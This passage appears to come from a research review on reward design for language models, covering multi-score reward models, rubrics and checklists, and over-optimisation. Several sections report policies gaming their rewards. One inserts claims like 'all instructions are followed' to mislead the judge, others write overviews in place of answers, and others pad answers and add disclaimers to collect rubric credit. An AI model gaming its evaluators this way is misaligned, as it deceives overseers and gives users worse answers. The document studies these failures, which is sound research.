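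This is good evidence for the coverage view, but it has weaknesses. The relevance, factuality and completeness scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, and those models make many mistakes. The relevance model classifies only 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. Rouge is independent of the reward models, but it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one in similar words. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about displacement, because Wu and colleagues measured no specific quality that all the rewards left out.

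### The same three rewards with different weights

Wu and colleagues searched for weights that let all three scores rise during training. The balance in the full run is therefore partly due to tuning, and a small change in one weight upsets it. They kept the weight on factuality at 0.5 and the weight on completeness at 0.3, and varied only the weight on relevance. The results below are for the test questions, so the starting model's figures differ from those above.

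| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 | not reported |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

At a weight of 0.4, completeness ends below the starting model, and at 0.2 relevance does, although the reward scores both qualities throughout. The incentive for padding fits this pattern, since a true but irrelevant sentence adds a net 0.1 to the reward at the highest weight and 0.3 at the lowest. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines failures of this sort as a property of the combined reward and not of any single score, which seems right here because each of Wu and colleagues' reward models is the same in every row.

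The two qualities also traded off during training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered, before the scores settled. A developer who stopped at step 250 would have concluded that the completeness reward wasn't working.

Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers Rouge by 0.9 points, about as much as leaving out the completeness reward. At least for this task, setting the weights well matters about as much as adding the completeness reward.

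### Reward models that give several scores

Wu and colleagues used a separate model for each fault, whereas a multi-objective reward model gets all its scores from one language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score for each attribute. They then train the model to minimise the squared difference between these scores and human ratings.

Much of this work relies on two sets of ratings from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected new ratings for the same five attributes on a scale from 0 to 4. At least three annotators rated each answer, and the team discarded about half of the annotations to keep quality high, leaving 21,362 rated answers.

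The five attributes in HelpSteer2 measure fewer than five independent qualities. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so for these answers a correctness score adds little to the helpfulness score. Complexity and verbosity describe style, and more of either isn't necessarily better. Annotators also agreed much less about coherence (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79). A policy trained on all five scores may therefore have only two or three reliable signals about quality.

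Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used eight datasets to train a model, ArmoRM, that predicts a longer list of 19 scores, including honesty and safety. A small network sets the scores' weights for each prompt, which are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight if a prompt might draw out an unsafe answer, but it hardly matters for a mathematics problem. Coverage therefore varies from prompt to prompt, because an attribute with a weight near zero is effectively omitted from the reward for that prompt.

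Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. To prevent this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose each λ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers. This is a sensible fix for ranking those answers, but Lamparth and colleagues' proof implies that it can't guarantee the bias won't return once a policy writes answers unlike them.

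### Better ranking is not yet a better policy

The main results for both models are scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. ArmoRM got 89.0%, while an ordinary preference model built on the same language model got 83.6%. The largest HelpSteer2 model got 92.0%.

The number of attributes explains only part of this, if any. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets. It scored 66.1% with the original HelpSteer ratings, 73.9% with an older set of plain preference data, and 88.8% with HelpSteer2, which has the same five attributes as HelpSteer. The quality of the ratings evidently mattered much more than the number of attributes.

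Ranking accuracy on RewardBench is also a poor guide to training, because the benchmark's answers are fixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers commonly report accuracy on a fixed set of preferences without first showing that it predicts how good the trained policy will be. Testing whether several scores protect a policy therefore requires training a policy on them.

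In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues built reward models with two outputs on a shared language model. One output is an ordinary preference score, and the other gives the five HelpSteer2 scores. They trained a small policy, Gemma-2B, with PPO and no KL penalty, and tracked its scores from a "gold" reward model that it never trained on. Researchers use a gold model as a stand-in for human judgement, and it is usually much larger than the proxy, the reward model the policy trains on (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Over-optimisation shows up as a gold score that falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

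With an ordinary preference reward, the gold score rose slowly and then declined, whereas with the two-output model it kept rising throughout training. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare answers to 500 prompts. It chose the new policy's answer 75.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 23.8%. GPT-4o was instructed to consider depth and level of detail, so it may have favoured longer answers, but the margin is large.

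These results also show that a reward model's small lead on a ranking benchmark can accompany a large lead for the policy trained with it. On one set of training data, the two-output model scored at most 2.6 points higher on RewardBench than any version of GRM, a rival method that also trains the reward model to keep generating text. Yet the policy trained with the two-output model beat a GRM-trained policy by 65.7% to 33.6%.

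The most successful version doesn't actually widen the reward. Its training signal is the preference score alone, and the five attribute scores do their work earlier, by changing what the shared language model learns to notice. Adding the attribute scores to the reward gave about the same result. Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem, which says that for some constants c and ε

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

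so a high preference score guarantees a reasonable average across the attributes. The theorem assumes that preferences and attribute scores are positively correlated overall. It also limits only the average, so one attribute could still collapse if the others made up for it.

Adding a poor set of scores can make a reward worse. Zhang and colleagues trained the preference model and the five-score model separately and combined their outputs. When they used the combination to pick the best of many sampled answers, it did worse than the preference model alone. The five-score model was the weaker of the two, and a Gemma-based version scored only 50.6% to 55.8% on RewardBench by itself, hardly better than guessing. Under PPO, however, the gold score rose steadily with the combination, while it fell with ODIN, an earlier method that scores only quality and length.

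The advantage may also shrink as reward models improve. When the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data, a preference reward built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral showed no clear over-optimisation. The two-output model still reached higher gold scores, so the extra ratings helped even though there was no collapse to prevent.

### Qualities outside the list

Zhang and colleagues did look at individual attributes. Under the ordinary preference reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under the two-output model, all five rose. The coverage view predicts this result, but the scores came from the new reward model's own attribute output, which shares most of its network with the preference score that the policy was trained to raise. A policy that learned to exploit the shared part could raise all five scores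 without improving its responses. The five attributes are also the ones the reward model was trained to score, so they don't show what happened to qualities it left out. The overall judgments from the gold model and GPT-4o might reflect damage to those qualities, but they wouldn't show which ones declined.

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, come closest to the missing test. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of two of ArmoRM's scores, correctness and helpfulness, and also measured honesty, coherence and ArmoRM's overall score. With two standard training methods, performance dropped noticeably on the three measures left out of training.

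That fits the theory of omitted attributes, but it is weak evidence. Sahu and Wells show the drop on a chart without giving numbers, for 128 prompts, and ArmoRM did all the scoring. The two rewarded scores, correctness and helpfulness, were nearly identical in HelpSteer2, so the reward may have covered little more than one quality. Above all, Sahu and Wells didn't train policies on fewer or more scores for comparison. Rewarding two scores failed to protect the rest, but we can't tell whether the number of scores made a difference.

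Sahu and Wells reduced the drop without adding any scores. Their methods prepare the policy for preferences that differ somewhat from those in the training data, for example by giving more weight to the training pairs on which it does worst. Policies trained this way did better on the three unseen measures. Some of the damage that seems to come from leaving qualities out of the scores may therefore come from fitting the included scores too closely.

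None of these studies trains one policy on a narrow list and another on a wider one, then has an independent judge measure a specific quality missing from both lists. The displacement view therefore remains untested for fine-grained and multi-attribute rewards. Wu and colleagues' Rouge scores and Zhang and colleagues' gold scores make a large hidden loss less likely, since either might have fallen if an important quality had declined sharply. These scores probably wouldn't reflect a smaller loss, such as a policy becoming more overconfident.

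Work on image generation suggests that the kind of score a developer adds may matter. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training an image model on GenEval, an automatic check that the requested objects appear. The model produced the right objects in simplified scenes, often with no background. Adding a reward model of overall human preference brought back richer scenes and more natural compositions. Nobody had to list backgrounds as an attribute, because people already generally preferred pictures that had them. A broad score is less precise than a named attribute, but it can penalise faults the developer hasn't thought of.

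## Evidence for rubrics and checklists as rewards

For open-ended tasks, developers now mostly use rubrics, rather than a fixed set of separate scores, to make the reward cover more qualities. Policies trained with rubrics usually outperform policies trained on a single score. But many of the tests used to compare them are also rubrics, so they can miss the same qualities that the reward leaves out.

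### From a prompt to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Given a question and a reference answer, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). When criteria are scored one by one, these labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.

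One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose) for a full correction, but correcting that quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A says only "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." Answer B correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and says that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution, but then recommends the full 780 mEq.

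| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full amount | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | no | yes |
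| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | no |
| Reward (weight earned ÷ 5.3) | | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The dangerous answer gets twice the reward of the safe one. A lenient judge might also give it credit for showing the calculation, which would raise its reward to 0.51. A complete and safe answer would get 1, so training should favour such answers once the policy can produce them. Until then, training on a group that contains only answers like these two would push the policy towards the dangerous one.

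Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using this weighted sum.

### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was 7%.

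Like the training reward, HealthBench scores answers against a checklist. Its criteria are new, but GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes could score well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond is a held-out evaluation, but it scores only which option the policy picks, so it can't detect padding or a misleading tone.

Another policy in the study was trained on the same four criteria for every prompt: accuracy, completeness, brevity and practical usefulness. These cover most of what people want from a medical answer, but the policy did worse than those trained on question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the common ways answers to it fail. Including an attribute in the reward apparently does little unless the judge can tell from the criterion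 which answers have it.

A further experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. A policy trained on the judge's unaided ratings scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one. Rubrics written from reference answers added about four more points, bringing the score to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

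The study tested coverage most directly by comparing rubrics of different breadth on the same 1,000 prompts. Training on the essential criteria alone gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for all the criteria. This supports the view that broader coverage helps, but the gain is small, and dropping the category labels raised the score further, to 38.8%.

Removing the pitfall criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague or irrelevant. This weakness matters because pitfall criteria are the natural place to penalise bloat or overconfidence.

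Rubrics probably help partly by making judging easier, as Wu and colleagues' fault labels did. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score barely moved, from 24.9% to 25.0%. But policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge gained 2.6 points, so the pattern is uneven.

### Checklists for following instructions

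In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary requests. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a checklist for each. The same model scored two sampled answers from 0 to 100 on every item, and a short program also checked items such as required keywords. The answer with the higher weighted average score counted as better.

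They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For comparison, they repeated the training with other ways of choosing the better answer. Three of the methods used the same 72-billion-parameter judge, which gave one overall score, scores for four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), or checklist scores. Another used Skywork, an ordinary reward model trained on preferences.

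| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

IFEval and InFoBench test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. IFEval checks this with programs, while InFoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements, which makes it similar to the training checklists. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have a model compare whole answers with GPT-4's, so they serve as a held-out evaluation of general quality. The Arena-Hard figures include a correction for style and the AlpacaEval figures one for length, so a policy gains less by writing longer answers.

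On InFoBench, the policy trained with the checklist scored eight points higher than the one trained with an overall score, and the one trained with four fixed qualities fell about halfway between. On general quality, the checklist did no better than the four qualities, and Skywork beat it on both benchmarks. On instruction following, however, the Skywork policy improved on InFoBench but got slightly worse on IFEval. On FollowBench, another instruction-following benchmark, its share of answers that met every constraint fell from 71.4% to 69.5%, while the checklist policy's rose to 75.3%. Each method thus did best on the qualities its scores represented most directly. Only the checklist policy improved on the starting model on all five benchmarks, so its general quality still rose, though less than the Skywork policy's.

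A checklist extracted from a request may also omit safety, because a harmful answer can do exactly what the user asked. On the safety part of RewardBench, the checklist scores ranked the better answer higher 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. None of the five benchmarks tests whether the trained policy became less safe.

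These results come from fairly mild optimisation. The policy learned from a fixed set of answers the starting model had written, so it had little chance to learn to produce a new kind of answer that meets the checklist without being useful.

### Deriving criteria from good and bad answers

A model that writes a checklist from the request alone tends to repeat the request item by item. Viswanathan and colleagues instead generated answers of varying quality and asked the model to list the ways those answers could fail. Policies trained on these checklists scored higher than policies trained on checklists written from the request alone on FollowBench (75.3% vs. 72.8%) and IFEval (78.6% vs. 76.9%), but not on InFoBench.

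Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, extended this approach to qualities that users want but don't ask for. They gave a language model a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model first listed the prompt's explicit requirements ("hard rules"). It then identified differences that could explain the preference and restated each as a general principle that doesn't mention the topic. For instance, "the better answer correctly says that Zeus is a myth" would have to become a principle about factual accuracy. To filter out poor rubrics, they had a model use each rubric to choose between the two answers, and kept the rubric only if the choice matched the original preference.

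They then trained a smaller model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone. One test prompt was for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric included the paragraph limit as a hard rule and added two principles the user never mentioned: keeping a consistent tone and avoiding unnecessary elaboration. This is a plausible way to find omitted attributes automatically.

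Liu and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a judge trained to use these rubrics. Their policy scored 53.1 on Arena-Hard and 41.3 on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.4 and 37.1 for Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist policy. The two policies scored about the same on instruction following. The higher scores on held-out comparisons of whole answers are consistent with the principles capturing something the checklists had missed, but they don't prove it, because the judge and the training settings also differed.

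Judging accuracy averaged 57.7% across several benchmarks when an untrained model both wrote and applied the rubrics, and 70.1% when models trained for each job were used. Liu and colleagues credit the gain to the contrast between answers and the filtering, but the comparison can't show how much came from better rubrics and how much from a better-trained judge.

The method can also miss faults. If the preferred and rejected answers are equally padded, comparing them won't suggest a criterion about padding. The filter won't catch the omission, because a rubric without that criterion can still rank the preferred answer higher. Faults that appear only after heavy training will also be missing from pairs collected beforehand.

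### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric's accuracy matters most for the best answers. Their argument starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty, which is that the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting model's probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Small differences near the top of the scale have large effects because of the exponential. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward measures it perfectly, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of answers and less than 1% to the bottom half.

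Average quality in this example rises from 0.50 before training to 0.90. If the reward ranks the bottom half of the answers in reverse order, quality still reaches 0.90, because the trained policy rarely produces those answers. If it reverses the top half instead, quality reaches only 0.60. The policy moves equally far from the starting model in each case, so the KL penalty can't be used to detect the error.

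The theorem behind these figures assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards. A rubric that omits an attribute breaks this assumption, since a short, accurate answer and a more complete but padded one may be equally good yet score differently. The theory therefore shows which errors are most damaging, but doesn't model omission as a cause of them.

Rubrics are prone to scoring great and merely good answers the same, because both may meet every criterion. To address this, *Chasing the Tail* gives GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and asks it to revise the rubric to distinguish them. Repeating the process focuses the new criteria on the best answers available.

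In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for saying that urgent imaging is needed and another for noting that other nerves may be affected. The answers then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last version drew on 16 models. The win rates are against a stronger version of the same Qwen model.

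| Rubric used in training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
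| Revised with four varied great pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1's own criteria. The team used one model for both so that disagreements between rubric writer and judge would not confuse the comparison. HealthBench and PRBench, which has expert-written criteria for professional questions, are outside benchmarks that, like the reward, score answers with rubrics. Scores on both also rise, but by less.

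Rubrics written from the prompt alone had no advantage over an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with a reward model based on GPT-4.1's preferences had a medical win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304, at least as good as the policy trained on those rubrics. The rubrics gave better results only after they were revised using great answers.

When the team trained for longer, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics revised only once, peaked early and then declined quickly on both win rate and benchmark score. With the most thoroughly revised rubrics, performance held up for much longer before it declined. The theory of incomplete rewards predicts this pattern for a reward that is better but still incomplete. The result is good evidence that improving a rubric in this way delays over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it.

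Even after revision, the rubrics make enough errors that qualities they leave out could still decline. On pairs of strong answers, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Revising them with four varied pairs raised this rate only to 47.9%.

It is also unclear how much the revisions widened the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the changes to their medical rubrics by type. The largest group (16.7%) required explicit statements or justifications, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions and only 0.5% concerned communication quality or tone. Most of the improvement may therefore come from measuring correctness and completeness more finely, with the revisions adding little to protect qualities such as brevity.

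### Criteria added after gaming appeared

In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added one requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. All their main results include this requirement, and they don't report how often the overviews appeared with and without it.

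*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at Meta. The team trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, rewarding answers that met every criterion in the rubric. The policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The team then added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no last sentence cut off.

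One example of the effect is a teacher's request for jokes about the numbers 1 to 10, in which about half the jokes should mention fruit or vegetables. Without the extra criteria, the policy followed most of its jokes with a note on the requirements they met. It then announced a revision of one joke and reprinted the set repeatedly. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. This answer was cleaner but still didn't meet the request, because all five jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables.

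He et al. say the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative, and they don't count how often the remarks appeared under each reward. They had also trained a better judge, raising its agreement with human markers from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, and they credit it with reducing the gaming too. The remarks worked because the judge accepted an answer's claims about itself, so the new criteria may have compensated for the judge's errors more than they added a quality missing from the reward.

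The complete method raised the share of answers meeting every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1% on the team's own benchmark. Like the reward, this benchmark uses rubrics, but experts wrote them and the judge is different. On MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark that also uses rubrics, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. On IFEval, which checks answers with code, the score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. None of these figures isolates the effect of the two added criteria.

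Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on part of the AdvancedIF benchmark, whose rubrics often include limits on length and format. The average rubric score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter. The improvement is on the same kind of criteria that training rewarded. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the developers used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

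Adding criteria by hand works only against gaming that someone has already noticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an attempt to address gaming before training begins, by simulating how a policy might exploit a rubric and then repairing the rubric.

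## When rubric scores rise and unlisted qualities fall

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how rubric training affects qualities the rubric leaves out. In their medical experiments, the same judges mostly preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

### Four training runs and a panel of judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. Each field had one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used GRPO with a small KL penalty and limited answers to 2,000 tokens.

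GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel, which took no part in training. The panel rescored answers against the rubric to find judging errors, and compared whole answers without the rubric to find what the rubric left out.

The panel is made of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against medical experts' marks on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored an F1 of 0.80 to 0.81 (1 is perfect), while the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.76 and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.80. The panel is therefore a good check on the weak judge, but when it disagrees with the strong judge, it isn't clear which is right.

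### Damage from the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a policy gains from bad judging by comparing its answers at intervals of 25 training steps. They calculated what share of the newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

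Part of the rise in the share of mistaken credit could occur even if the policy never learned to exploit the judge, because once real improvements run out, mistakes make up more of the new credit. But the panel's marks show that the medical policy did get worse. Its rubric score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing. Its HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The share of mistaken credit rose by about 25 points for larger policies too, at both 14 and 32 billion parameters.

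In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of judge error by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on rubric scores plus a bonus for answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas ordinary rubric training raised it to 47.4. A biased judge can therefore make a model worse even when the rubric stays the same.

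In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the strong judge, however, the training score and the panel's score rose closely together. The panel would also have given these policies most of the credit they earned. So if the policies' answers still got worse, judge error can't be the main explanation.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The main comparison was between the untrained model and the final policy from the strong-judge run, on 500 medical prompts. Panel members preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On 432 prompts, there was a majority winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the opposite happened on only 8.

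The judges without a rubric also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the average ratings for the medical prompts. The last column gives the change when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
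| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel members, who never saw the rubric, reported that completeness rose and that factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell. The gain in completeness is therefore real. The policy learned what the rubric rewarded, but this lowered the other qualities and made the answers worse overall.

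Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts this pattern for heavy training on an incomplete reward, including a final result worse than the starting point. Re-marking the answers against the old rubric would not have revealed the decline, even with three of the best models then available.

Training with a stronger judge considerably reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 with the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. (These figures seem to be GPT-5.4's ratings alone, which would explain the small difference from the table.) In science, the fall shrank from 1.65 to 0.31, though the strong-judge policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model. A weak judge probably worsens the effect of the rubric's omissions because it gives credit for merely mentioning a point, which encourages the policy to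 mention more of them. The medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

### How far to trust the judging without a rubric

The instructions given to the judges without a rubric may have skewed the result, because they had the judges look for the faults that the trained policy turned out to have. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges also had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score.

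Instructions of this kind can change win rates greatly. When Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, evaluated several of their own policies with the same instructions and then with a different set, one policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't try the new instructions on a policy trained with ordinary rubrics, so nobody knows whether Mahmoud and colleagues' result would hold under them.

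The direction of the medical result is probably still right, because it also appears under different tests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on RubricHub's medical rubrics with three random seeds. Two judges with their own instructions, which also discouraged unnecessary length, preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of the comparisons with a clear winner. More importantly, the trained model's score on held-out criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to be an accident of using a single training run for each set-up.

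In a repeat of the experiment, on 300 prompts, the policy's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. The theory suggests that quality often rises before it falls, but any rise here was over before the team saved its first checkpoint.

Outside medicine, the results are mixed. In science, one of the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* nearly always preferred the trained policy, while the other preferred the untrained model about nine times in ten. For writing tasks, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy. Medical answers may be especially prone to getting worse because a long, thorough answer can make the important advice hard to find, whereas a story may benefit from more detail.

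### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the criteria check. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics into two broad kinds. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement or an invented rule. Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. (The rest fit neither description.)

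This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is harder to list the faults a response might have than the contents it should include. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when the pitfalls their language model wrote made no difference to training.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimer criteria are among the easiest to meet, since a policy can add much the same warning to almost any medical answer.

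Because of the weights, the decline in absence-based criteria barely lowered the reward. The increase in presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points out of 100, and the decrease in absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2. The absence-based criteria that prohibit particular content make up 5% of the total weight, and the untrained model met 59.4% of them. If the trained policy had violated all of them, it would have lost about 3 points and still scored far higher than the untrained model.

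The rubrics partly cover the neglected qualities. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors have 3.6% of the weight, and the policy met slightly more of these after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%). Compliance with the prohibitions fell from 59.4% to 53.0% even though the reward scored them, which is the kind of loss the trade-off view predicts. Giving a quality almost no weight will have much the same effect as leaving it out, and this experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

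Another explanation, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues for, is that adding the scores together causes the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues can't rule this out because all their runs used a weighted sum.

### The comparison with HealthBench

HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. On its prompts, judges with and without a rubric agreed on the winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the RubricHub prompts. The judges without a rubric also found a much smaller decline in overall quality (0.24 points). Mahmoud and colleagues say these smaller effects are consistent with a more balanced rubric.

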